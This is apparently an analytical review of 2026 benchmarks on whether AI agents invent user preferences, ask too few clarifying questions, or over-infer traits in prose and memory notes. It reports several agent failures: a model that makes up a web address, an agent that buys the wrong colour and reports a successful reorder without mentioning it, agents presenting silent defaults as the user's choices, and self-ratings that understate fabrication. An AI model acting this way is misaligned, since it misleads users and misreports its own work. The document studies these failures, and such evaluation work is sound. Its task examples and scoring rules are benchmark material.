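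Low Transfer scores do not measure invention, because an agent gets no credit whether it leaves the flight class empty or books business class, and only the second imposes anything on the user. The reference answer is also an assumption. Yoon and colleagues assembled many of their users from separate conversations in existing datasets, so these users are not real people who book cheap restaurants and want economy seats. They asked 19 people to classify the values, and the answers matched the benchmark's cost labels 89.7% of the time. But those people judged whether an economy seat is a low-cost choice, not whether someone who economises on dinner will also economise on flights, which is what Transfer requires the model to infer. A model that does not make this inference may just be cautious.

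Some cases in MPT do test whether a model invents preferences. In these, the history supports no preference that the argument could express, so the model should leave the argument empty and loses points if it fills it. These cases are more like the hotel user's rating filter than anything in APOLLO is. They number at most 648, or 14% of the benchmark, and the main results average them with the rest.

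Yoon and colleagues also measured how conflicting evidence affects the agents. For each case they count the past observations that support the preference (S), compete with it (C) or have nothing to do with it (U), and calculate an interference score:

I = (4C + 0.25U) / (S + 4C + 0.25U)

A history with three supporting and eight unrelated observations scores 2/5, or 0.4. Adding one competing observation, such as a full-size rental car, raises the score to 6/9, or 0.67. The weights are a choice, but they roughly fit the results. When models read the full history, F1 was about 23 points lower when the share of competing evidence was 0.1 higher, but only 1.4 points lower when the share of unrelated evidence was 0.1 higher. The three hotel bookings at different prices are a mild case of competing evidence.

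The opposite mistake is to infer too much. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping agents in a simulated Chinese store with products from the Taobao marketplace. In the personalised tasks, the agent receives a profile of the user, including age, spending tier and favourite brands, and a request with those details removed. The agent doesn't have to retrieve anything, so its personalisation errors are mainly errors of interpretation.

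The team worked out error types by hand, then had GPT-5 classify Claude-4-Sonnet's failed runs. Of the personalisation errors, 55.8% were omissions, in which the agent did not fully use the profile. Another 35.7% were over-interpretations, in which it stretched limited information into constraints that were too specific or too strict, like inferring a $150 ceiling from three hotel prices. In most of the rest, the agent confused what the user needed now with what they generally liked.

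The 35.7% is a share of the personalisation errors in failed runs, not of all tasks. It excludes cases in which the agent over-interpreted the profile but still bought the right product. It also depends on which interpretations GPT-5 classed as too strict. The profiles may make the problem look smaller than it is, because Wang and colleagues had a language model draft them from the target products before people revised them. Most details in these profiles are therefore likely to matter for the purchase, whereas a real shopper's record contains many that don't.

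Some tasks let the agent check its assumptions with a simulated shopper, but it often didn't. In nearly 80% of Claude-4-Sonnet's errors at the purchase step, the agent bought a product without confirming the details or after the shopper had explicitly rejected it.

### Completing a task and completing it for this user

Of these benchmarks, UserToolBench, from August 2026, tests the most recent models, including GPT-5.4. Yin and colleagues base the reference calls on a user profile that they hide from the model, which sees only past interactions, the current request and the available tools. About a third of the 799 scored tasks need one tool, a third need several, and a third lack some information that the agent needs.

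The team scores each run in two ways. Exact accuracy requires calling the same tools as the reference, in the same order, with the same values for every argument that matters to the decision. Relaxed accuracy accepts any valid calls that complete the explicit request and are consistent with everything the history makes unambiguous.

| Model | Relaxed, all tasks | Exact, all tasks | Relaxed, missing information | Exact, missing information |
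|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.7% | 32.0% | 65.1% | 42.2% |
| GLM-5 | 69.7% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.6% | 42.5% | 53.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 64.8% | 37.0% | 40.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.0% | 34.3% | 35.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5.4 completed about two-thirds of the tasks but matched the reference on less than a third. Yin and colleagues interpret such gaps as cases where the agent does something plausible that doesn't fit the user's established preferences. This must explain some of the gap, but exact matching also penalises harmless differences. Most tasks have a single reference, so if the reference puts the hotel search before the restaurant search, an agent that searches for restaurants first fails even if it makes the same bookings. An agent also fails if it chooses a different value that would suit the user equally well. Yin and colleagues acknowledge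 this and list scoring against several acceptable answers as an open problem.

They also tried to show that most mismatches are serious. In an audit of seven models, they found slight deviations from the user's preferences at rates of 0.3% to 2.1%, and major ones, such as a wrong tool or a violated constraint, at 29% to 66%. But these figures may not explain the gap between the strict and relaxed tests. The same models failed the relaxed test on 30% to 61% of tasks, nearly the same range. If the audit's rates are also shares of all tasks, the major deviations could largely be in runs that failed even the relaxed test. The audit would then not explain the runs that failed only the strict test, many of which could be harmless.

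These tests provide little direct evidence of invented preferences. Yin and colleagues labelled failed runs by type, allowing several labels per run, and found that the agent failed to recover an implicit preference in only 5% to 17% of them. They caution that such an error often shows up later in the run as a wrong tool or a missing call. The label also doesn't show whether the agent replaced the preference with an invented one or left it out.

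The tasks with missing information bear more directly on the question. The agent must infer the missing detail if the history settles it and otherwise ask the user. Performance on single-tool tasks was a poor guide to performance on these. Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 58.0% exact accuracy on single-tool tasks but 19.5% on these, while GPT-5.4 reached 40.2% and 42.2%. However, an agent can lose points either by asking for something the user has already revealed or by guessing something that only the user knows, and the score doesn't show which. A test such as iPrefBench has to separate these two mistakes.

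In one published example, a user asked for the author and publication date of a news article that had come up earlier, and said they hadn't saved its address. The history named the publication and the subject, so a search would have found the article. Instead of searching, a GPT model requested the details from a web address that it had made up from the publication's name and the topic. The error has the same form as an invented rating filter, although a web address is not a preference. The model filled an argument with a plausible, well-formed value without checking whether anything supported it.

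A longer history did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.4's exact accuracy fell from 52% in the first third of a user's interactions to 31% in the last third, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 30% to 45%. More history can help correct a guess, but it also gives the model more to search through, and models differ in how well they handle that.

### Histories from real shoppers

In the tests so far, somebody decided what the user preferred and then wrote or assembled a history to match. Real people leave evidence without meaning to, and much of it doesn't indicate any preference. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of shoppers' actions instead. It pairs each shopper's original, underspecified search with their history and with products they viewed, and the agent has to choose among those products.

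Current models handled explicit searches well but struggled with searches from the early stage of shopping, when the agent has to work out both what the person is looking for and what they like. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to ineffective use of the history. Adding a simple step that rewrites the search using the history consistently improved results. This matches the retrieval failures in Persona2Web and the omissions in ShopSimulator. In all three, agents neglected the evidence more often than they read too much into it. Neglect still matters for invention, because an agent that hasn't used the evidence must get the user's preferences from somewhere else.

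With logs of real behaviour, researchers don't have to assume that a thrifty diner is also a thrifty traveller, but they no longer know what the person wanted. A shopper who picked a product with 4.7 stars may have cared about the rating, the price or the colour. Shoppers also choose only from the products they see, so the log can't show that they would have preferred one that the store ranked too low for them to see. A benchmark built on these logs can show that an agent chose differently from the shopper, but somebody would still have to examine the agent's reasoning or filters to establish that it invented a preference.

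## Tests in which only the user knows the answer

Ask-only details, such as the size of tomorrow's dinner party, are those an agent can learn only by asking the user. An agent that fills one in without asking has either guessed or accepted whatever was already in the form. If the user's history contains the right value and the agent still gets it wrong, it may instead have misread the history. To study ask-only details, researchers have to give the agent somebody to ask, usually another language model playing the user.

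### How iPrefBench works

Ning and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Apple, published iPrefBench on 27 October 2026. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps for things like restaurants, flights, shopping and payments. It sees screenshots and taps, types and swipes. All the data on the phone belong to one fictional person, Jordan Avery. At the start of each task the agent receives the log of 3,051 past events, and it can ask Jordan a question at any point. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan, with instructions to answer what the agent asks and volunteer nothing else.

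The team had coding agents draft 188 tasks, which eight people revised and two others tried out on the phone. The team kept 130. Reviewers labelled each detail missing from a request as inferable or ask-only, and 76 of the tasks have at least one ask-only detail. In one of these, Jordan says that a friend paid for both their tickets to a show last night and asks the agent to send the friend Jordan's share. The agent can't tell from the log that the friend was Theo Nguyen or that the share was $85.

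Apps fill in many fields in advance, which makes ask-only details hard to test. If a reservation form starts at two people and Jordan wants a table for two, an agent that ignores the party size will still get it right. The reviewers therefore chose ask-only values that differ from the app's preset wherever they could. In a task about a Japanese dinner, for instance, the form starts at two and Jordan wants a table for three. Avoiding the presets probably makes the agents look worse than they would in ordinary use, since developers tend to choose presets that suit many people.

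A judge model, also Claude Sonnet 5, checks each run against a list of criteria. Some concern actions, such as whether the agent made a reservation. Others concern personalisation, such as whether the reservation was for the right restaurant, time and number of people. The agent succeeds at a task only if it meets every criterion.

The team also scores the agent's questions. Let U be the number of ask-only details across all tasks, E the number of those that the agent asked about, and Q the number of separate pieces of information it requested. A question about both the date and the party size adds two to Q, and asking the same thing twice also adds two. Then

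recall = E / U

precision = E / Q

Suppose Jordan wants a table at "my usual restaurant" and the agent asks which restaurant that is and how many people are coming. The log identifies the restaurant, so only the second question was necessary, and precision is 1/2. The agent should also have asked about the time, so recall is also 1/2. An agent could reach perfect recall by asking about everything, but its precision would fall.

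Agents were instructed to check the log first, then to ask rather than guess if an important detail was still uncertain. Unlike APOLLO's agents, they were allowed to ask, so they did not have to guess.

### Completed actions, missing questions

All seven agents show the gap between completed actions and correct tasks described earlier for Claude Opus 5, the best agent. All figures in the table are percentages.

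| Agent | Tasks correct | Actions completed | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
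| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

Every agent did worse on ask-only details than on inferable ones, and none asked about more than 44.2% of the details it had no other way to learn. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 113 ask-only details, which would mean Opus 5 asked about 50 of them. It made 76 requests in all, so about a third were for something the log already contained, something irrelevant, or something it had asked before. With only 130 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the order of neighbouring agents in the table could easily change.

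The agents often don't recognise that they need to ask, but the judge model rated nearly all the questions they did ask as specific and answerable. The main lapse was that agents sometimes asked Jordan to list options, such as the colours in stock, that were already on the screen.

Some agents also got ask-only details right without asking. By the same reckoning, Kimi K3 asked about 18 ask-only details, which covers at most 18 of the 76 tasks that have any. Even if each answer settled every ask-only detail in its task, those tasks would account for only 24 points of Kimi's 39.3% score. At least 15 points must come from tasks in which it asked for none of these details and a guess or a preset happened to be right, despite the reviewers' precautions. Those values had no more support than the wrong ones, but they count as successes in the task score. Counting only failures would therefore understate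 how often agents act on unsupported values.

Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in the 13 tasks where the option Jordan usually prefers was unavailable, and they did better on ask-only details in those tasks. Other tasks contained a conflict that didn't block the agent. In 11 of them the request contradicted one of Jordan's habits, and in 10 the habit had recently changed. Personalisation scores on these tasks were below average, with no comparable drop in completed actions. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents respond better to visible obstacles than to uncertainty they have to notice for themselves.

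A study by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), *AM-Bench*, fits this explanation, although it used no user history. They gave agents 48 computer tasks, then made the goal, the context or the constraints vague or removed them. When the goal was unclear or missing, the completion rate fell by 57.2 points, partly because agents paused to ask for information. When the constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the agents could not obey rules they had never seen and nobody replied to their questions, but they also seldom paused to ask about the constraints. A user's unstated preference about ratings is more like a missing constraint than a missing goal, since an agent can complete a hotel search without it.

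An agent may not ask the user even when it meets an obstacle. In one iPrefBench task, Jordan wants to reorder an insulated tumbler, and the log shows that the old one was cream. The agent noticed that cream might be out of stock and that the page had Rose Quartz selected. It bought the Rose Quartz tumbler without asking Jordan, who would have accepted black, and reported a successful reorder without mentioning the colour.

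### Four ways to get a detail wrong

The team examined every failed run by Claude Sonnet 5 (79 runs) and Qwen3.8-27B (96 runs) to find out how personalisation fails. They classified each error by where the answer had to come from and whether the agent had recognised that it had a decision to make.

| | The agent never considered the detail | The agent considered it and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
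| **Ask-only detail** | Silent default | Silent guess |
| **Inferable detail** | Missed inference | Wrong inference |

The paper's example of a silent default is the round trip described earlier, in which the agent kept the app's pre-filled dates. In its example of a silent guess, Jordan wanted a ride "with friends". The agent considered the size of the group, but it assumed there were at most four people and booked a car accordingly, when there were five.

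The Japanese dinner illustrates a missed inference. Jordan chooses a type of seat with every restaurant booking, and usually sits at the bar in an izakaya, a Japanese pub. The agent booked an izakaya but left the seating at "No Preference". In the team's example of a wrong inference, Jordan asked the agent to record "my usual morning workout". The agent found many morning runs in the log and started recording a run, but Jordan had switched to cycling over the past month.

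The dinner run also contains two silent defaults. The agent accepted the form's party of two and the first free slot, at 7:00, but Jordan wanted a table for three at 7:30. Before confirming, the agent noted that "everything matches the request", although Jordan had specified neither value. It had overlooked the defaults and then treated them as Jordan's preferences, which shows how close a silent default can be to a fabrication.

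At least one of the four errors occurred in 89% of Sonnet 5's failed runs (about 70) and 84% of Qwen's (about 81). The rest failed for other reasons, such as trouble operating an app. These shares are only an upper limit on how many failed runs could contain a silent guess, because they include runs in which the agent only overlooked or misread the log. The mix of errors was similar for the two agents, although Qwen failed more often. Qwen also frequently considered asking the user before it guessed, so at least some of its guesses were not oversights.

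Most of the published examples of details that an agent can learn only by asking are facts about the occasion, such as a date, an amount or the number of people, rather than tastes. An agent that assumes four passengers has invented a fact about the trip, while one that sets a minimum hotel rating of 4.5 has invented a preference. Both errors have the same cause if the agent fills any open field with something plausible, but iPrefBench can't show whether it does. A group of five will discover the mistake when the car arrives, but the user in the hotel example may never learn about the filter.

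### More history, fewer questions

Ning and colleagues tested whether an agent invents less when it knows more about the user. They showed the agent none of the log, selections of the events most similar to the request, or all 3,051 events.

Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of inferable details right without the log and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The full log brought no further improvement. Without the log, the agent could only have got details right by asking Jordan or relying on defaults that happened to fit.

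Performance on ask-only details hardly changed, as one would expect if agents treated them correctly, since the log doesn't contain the answers. But the agents asked fewer questions as they saw more history. Many of the dropped questions were unnecessary, so precision rose. Some were necessary, and Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, or from about 38 of the 113 ask-only details to 24.

An agent with a long history therefore seems less likely to ask questions, even about things the history can't settle. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the agent may mistake a related event for an answer, or the length of the log may distract it from what is missing. A company that gives its assistant a better memory should expect fewer errors about the user's usual restaurant and perhaps more about tomorrow's party size. In a separate test, the team made the agent ask its questions before starting.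 This raised recall considerably but also led to more unnecessary questions.

### The same shortage of questions on another phone

In *KnowU-Bench* (April 2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 11 models on a simulated Android phone with four fictional users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent sees a log of the user's past actions, some of them irrelevant, while GPT-4o plays the user and answers from a profile that the agent can't see. The benchmark has 42 tasks with complete instructions and 86 personalised tasks, such as ordering lunch, with vague instructions.

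Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall results. With complete instructions, it succeeded on 94% of the easier tasks and 71% of the harder ones, but it succeeded on only 44% of personalised tasks. Its average score on the personalised tasks was higher than its success rate, at nearly 80%, because runs could earn partial credit but needed a nearly perfect score to count as successes. It often got most of an order right but missed the payment method or the preferred app.

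The team sorted the agent's failures on personalised tasks by hand. Insufficient clarification accounted for 66.7%, partial satisfaction of the user's preferences for 27.1%, trouble operating the phone for 4.2%, and misidentified preferences for 2.1%. These percentages correspond to 48 failed runs. The agent asked about 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, asked about twice as many but succeeded less often, so asking more is not enough if the agent asks the wrong things or doesn't act on the answers.

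The 66.7% is also not a rate of invention, because the label means only that the agent should have asked, whatever it did instead. In the published example, the user wants the agent to remove "the clothes that I do not like" from a shopping cart. The log contains too little about the user's taste in clothes, and the agent keeps browsing the cart without asking. It fails the task, but this is less harmful than deleting clothes based on an invented taste.

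In a second example, the user asks the agent to remove the clothes "that I think are too expensive", and the agent deletes some from the wrong shopping app. The team labels this partial satisfaction because the agent understood the task but missed the user's preferred app. To choose which clothes to delete, though, the agent must also have decided what this user considers too expensive, and the label doesn't show whether it had any evidence for that. As in Persona2Web, a single label per run can obscure an invented limit when the agent also makes a more obvious mistake.

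KnowU-Bench also has 64 tasks in which the user makes no request, and the agent has to decide from the log and the current situation whether to do something. Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of them, 12 of them by intervening when it should not have. In these tasks an agent can act on a wish that the user doesn't have, whereas in the personalised tasks it can invent a detail of what the user wants.

Chen and colleagues did not record which missing details an agent could infer and which it could learn only by asking the user. Their results therefore confirm that agents ask too little but, unlike iPrefBench's, can't distinguish necessary questions from needless ones.

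### Choosing the highest-rated shop

VitaBench 2.0 has many more users, and its error analysis describes failures closer to the invented rating filter. Chen and colleagues wrote profiles for 56 fictional people, with 2,286 preferences in total, and gave each person a sequence of 10 to 20 tasks, 819 in all. Preferences appear, change and disappear over the sequence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50% of runs when it could see the full history. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of tasks.

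Some tasks depend on a fact that the agent has to find out. For example, one user drinks strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. She asks for a coffee to keep her alert in a meeting on the 26th but doesn't give the time. An agent that knows her habit still has to ask what time the meeting is. Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary personalised tasks and 27.4 on tasks with a missing fact like this, while GLM models averaged 36.4 and 19.3. Failure to ask probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the agent also has to find the conditional preference and can sometimes look up the missing fact instead of asking.

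Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the runs of two DeepSeek models to examine their errors. Most errors concerned preferences rather than tools, and they included falling back on highly rated or popular items. This fallback is a weaker form of the behaviour in the hotel example. An agent that picks the top-rated shop has assumed that the user cares most about ratings, but it has not imposed a minimum rating or a price limit.

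The benchmark penalises this habit unusually heavily. The instructions for generating shops require that the right one not have the highest rating and that at least two others rank above it. A further step adds unsuitable items with high ratings, competitive prices and names like "Best-Seller". An agent that goes by ratings will therefore fail most of these tasks, though it would often satisfy the customer on a real delivery platform. VitaBench 2.0 is good evidence that the habit exists, but it probably exaggerates how often the habit leads to a bad order.

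Some users do have rating limits. In the paper's longest example, a woman asks for a Cantonese dessert soup. Her history shows that she loves durian and wants delivery only from shops rated 4.3 or higher. Two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. (The right shop here has a perfect rating, so the rule about ratings evidently had exceptions.) An agent with the full history chose correctly, as did one that kept its own notes about her. A third agent retrieved only the records most similar to the request. Those records mentioned durian but not the rating limit, and the agent ordered from the 4.0 shop without checking.

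For this user, a filter of `min_rating=4.3` would have been a sound inference. A developer who banned rating filters to stop agents inventing them would have made her order worse. Better information would not solve everything, because the Claude and DeepSeek models averaged only 51 and 53 even when Chen and colleagues gave them the correct preferences for each task.

### What one persona and a simulated user leave out

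iPrefBench has 130 tasks but one user. If an agent's usual defaults happen to suit Jordan, it will look better than it is, and if they don't, it will look worse. Nor can a test with one person estimate how many people a given default would fail. In KnowU-Bench, Seed 2.0 Pro scored 71% for the researcher and 49% for the grandmother, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 72% and 79% for all four users. An evaluation with only the researcher would have made the two models look almost equal.

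How well agents complete a task also depends on how the user phrases the request. For *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 personas and had four of them request each of 74 tasks in their own words. The agents had no user history to consult. Across nine models, average task completion was 69% with the original instructions, 50% with requests from experts and 40% with requests from older adults. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked near the top on the original instructions but seventh on the older adults' requests. Although the study included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than the models in iPrefBench, the agents still often asked about the wrong things. Only 24% of their 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out.

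Simulated users are also easier to deal with than people. Ning and colleagues checked 89 of their simulated user's answers and found that 86 were accurate and covered only what the agent had asked. But a real user may be in a meeting, misremember a date or lose patience at the third question. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, notes that its pass rates apply to a user instructed to stay cooperative. In iPrefBench an unnecessary question lowers precision, but the simulated user doesn't get annoyed or start approving everything automatically. The results therefore don't show how many extra questions a real person would accept in exchange for fewer wrong guesses.

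The simulated user in VitaBench 2.0 answers questions about its preferences with phrases like "whatever" or "you decide", so the agent has to infer those preferences from the history. The user then accepts any recommendation that meets the explicit conditions of its request, even one that violates its preferences. Real customers may do the same when they can't see the alternatives, so their approval is weak evidence that the agent guessed well.

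Like APOLLO, iPrefBench has a more basic gap in that every missing detail has a right answer for the agent to find, unlike the minimum rating in the hotel example. The scoring also covers only the details that the reviewers listed. An agent that hid every restaurant rated below 4.5 would still pass if it booked one that met the listed criteria, and none of the scores would reflect the invented filter.

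## What models claim and remember about users

An agent can invent a preference without making a tool call. It might tell the user "since you prefer highly rated hotels", or save a similar note for next time. Neither hides a hotel that day, but a later agent may read the note as part of the user's history. Suppose the agent in the hotel example saves "prefers hotels rated 4.5 or higher". A month later, another agent finds the note and sets `min_rating=4.5`. The second agent's inference is sound if judged by the notes alone, but the first agent invented the preference, so an earlier agent's note can't count as independent evidence of what the user wants.

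### Three facts and six requests

Sun and colleagues built MirageBench, the benchmark in *The Personalization Mirage* (August 2026), to measure how far models go beyond what users have told them. It has 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as job, diet and living situation. The model receives only three remarks from the user, not the profile. One user, for example, is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over their coffee. The remarks usually reveal a job and a hobby or two. The team chose three to imitate the first days with a new assistant, when it has enough information to attempt personalisation but too little to do it reliably.

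Each user asks for the same six things: a dating profile, a weekend itinerary in an unfamiliar city, a letter of recommendation, a birthday gift idea for $100, a description of what the model thinks their home looks like, and its view of what stresses them most. The instructions tell the model to be "specific and personalized". Twelve models from seven families answered, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users, about 13 per answer. The judge gave each claim one of four labels. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge on 89.8% of them.

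| Label | Meaning | Example claim | What the user had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | The user enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing last weekend and found it amazing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | The user might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | Relies on what people in some group are supposedly like | The user's apartment is modern and functional | Works as a software engineer |
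| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | The user wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure | Climbs and has a cat |

The last two labels count as over-inference. If G, R, S and F are the numbers of grounded, reasonable, stereotype and fabricated claims, then

over-inference rate = (S + F) / (G + R + S + F)

The rate depends on what the judge accepts as one common-sense step. One late night is weak evidence that somebody is a night owl, about as weak as one economy ticket is as evidence that somebody prefers economy class. A stricter judge would have moved some reasonable claims into the last two categories and reported higher rates.

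All 12 models over-inferred, at rates from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of 41.6%. On average, 26% of a model's claims were grounded, 32% were reasonable, 11% were based on stereotypes and 31% were fabricated. The models made up details with no apparent basis about three times as often as they relied on a stereotype.

Sun and colleagues also divided the users into three groups of 50. Stereotypical users fit common expectations of their job or background, counter-stereotypical users defy them, and neutral users do neither. One counter-stereotypical user is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. The models over-inferred on 44.8% of claims about stereotypical users, 43.9% about neutral ones and 37.0% about counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models showed a gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical users.

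The models never saw the profiles, so the gap must come from the three remarks. A teacher who mentions a 500-pound deadlift gives a model a striking fact to write about and doesn't fit a common stereotype. Stereotype claims account for 5.1 points of the 7.8-point gap, and fabricated claims for the other 2.7. The rate measures how often claims lack support, so a lower rate doesn't mean that models describe unusual people more accurately. An unsupported guess that follows a stereotype is more likely to be false for someone who defies it.

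### Whether the tasks force invention

The kind of request mattered more than the choice of model.

| Request | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| What stresses me most | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
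| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

Nobody can tell what a user's apartment looks like from the user's job, hobby and cat. The user asked what the model *thinks* it looks like, which invites a guess, and the user can recognise the answer as one. The scoring makes no allowance for this, and counts even the answer that the apartment "probably" had a modern design as a stereotype claim. A letter of recommendation has to praise specific achievements, so models credited users with exceptional leadership and with mentoring junior colleagues. These inventions could do harm if the user sent the letter, but the request left the model few alternatives beyond refusing, asking for details or leaving blanks.

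Some of the claims counted as fabricated hardly seem like inventions. When a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the judge labels "the user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated because none of the three remarks mentions travel. But the request is also something the user said, and an agent that ignored what it implied would be useless. Sun and colleagues defend the rule but accept that it makes the rates an upper limit for tasks that presuppose facts about the user.

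The tasks don't fully explain the unsupported claims. A model can suggest a chalk bag to a climber without claiming anything else about them, yet 27% of claims in the gift answers had no support. Each answer made about 11 claims about the user, so roughly three were unsupported.

In a separate test, the team gave the models the same three remarks and asked them to list everything they could reasonably infer, with reasons. The judge found fault with only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims. The models stayed close to the evidence when asked for inferences but went far beyond it when asked to write something for the user. Being told to explain each inference may have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing task.

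The benchmark counts claims in prose, so developers can't read the 41.6% as the chance that an agent will invent an argument in a tool call. Prose can hold any number of claims, while a tool call has a fixed set of fields. An agent can also leave an optional rating filter empty without harming the call, whereas a letter with no achievements in it would be weak. These differences suggest a lower rate for tool calls. However, a field called `min_rating` may prompt the agent to supply a number that it would never have mentioned in prose. The gift request is the closest of the six to a shopping task, but even there no claim removes a product from view. MirageBench shows that models readily attribute unsupported traits to people, but only tests with tools can measure how often those traits become filters.

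### Models that check their own claims

One precaution is to have the model review its claims before saving them. After each answer, Sun and colleagues asked the same model to list the claims it had made about the user and apply the four labels. They then compared the over-inference rate based on the model's labels with the rate based on the judge's.

| Model | Rate by its own labels | Rate by the judge's labels |
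|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Among the 12 models, those with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher judged rates. Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was ρ = −0.60. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Much of the correlation comes from two older or smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and without them it is about −0.33.

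Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ mainly in how strictly they label their inferences. A lenient model labels nearly all of them reasonable, and the same leniency may lead it to invent more when it writes. Whatever the explanation, a developer who chose the model with the lowest self-reported rate would have picked the worst of the twelve.

Self-review was more useful for comparing answers from the same model. The team split each model's answers into those above and below its median judged rate, then used AUROC to measure how well the model's own ratings separated the two halves. AUROC here is the probability that the model rates a random answer from the worse half as worse than a random one from the better half, where chance is 0.5. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and eight of the twelve reached at least 0.75. A developer could therefore use a model's own ratings to decide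 which of its answers to inspect first. The model and the judge extracted their claims separately, so the result applies only to whole answers and can't show how well self-review identifies a single bad claim, such as an invented minimum rating.

### How a guess becomes part of the history

A false remark in one reply may do little damage if the assistant does not store it. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot with two of the fictional users to see what happens when models store notes about users. In each of eight rounds, the models received a new remark from the user and updated a structured memory with fields for observations, preferences, personality, demographics and predictions.

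GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 15.5 to 104.5. Growth was close to linear for nine of the models. The five models with the fastest growth removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of its memory each round and ended with 15 inferred attributes.

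The prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which favours longer lists. The pilot also counts every inferred attribute, including well-supported ones, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-5.5's 125 were inventions. Two users are also too few for precise figures. But the prompt did allow the models to remove contradicted entries, and the team found no case where a model removed an entry because it had been contradicted. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the entry after the seventh round, in which the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

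Memories from a real product look much better supported. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data to research. ChatGPT saved 96% of them without an explicit request. GPT-4o judged 77% to be stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% to be logical inferences, 5% to be weakly supported and 4% to be unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that they like Nirvana. The person probably does like Nirvana, but they could have been making a playlist for someone else.

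Weak and unsupported memories together make up 9%, far less than MirageBench's 41.6%. The two figures measure different things, since summarising what somebody said leaves less room for invention than writing their dating profile. The 9% includes some false alarms because the judge couldn't see uploaded files. It may also miss some inventions, because the judge compared each memory with earlier memories as well as the user's messages, and one bad memory could have made the next look well supported. This effect was probably small, since the average rating fell only from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5 when the judge saw just the user's messages from the same conversation.

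Even when few notes are invented, the way they are stored can mislead the agent. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that memory systems often store a habit confirmed over many interactions in the same form as a single incidental observation, so the agent can't weigh one against the other. A note can also reverse what the user meant. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a user says that a new fascination with parrots made them reconsider their old dislike, and the memory system records that they dislike parrots. In the benchmark's tests, memory systems accumulated such errors while extracting and updating notes, and the errors carried over into later answers.

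A note may also omit where its information came from. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something, such as their home city. In the other, the same statement comes from elsewhere, such as a third-party report in a search result or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never confirms it. They combined seven sets of note-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models.

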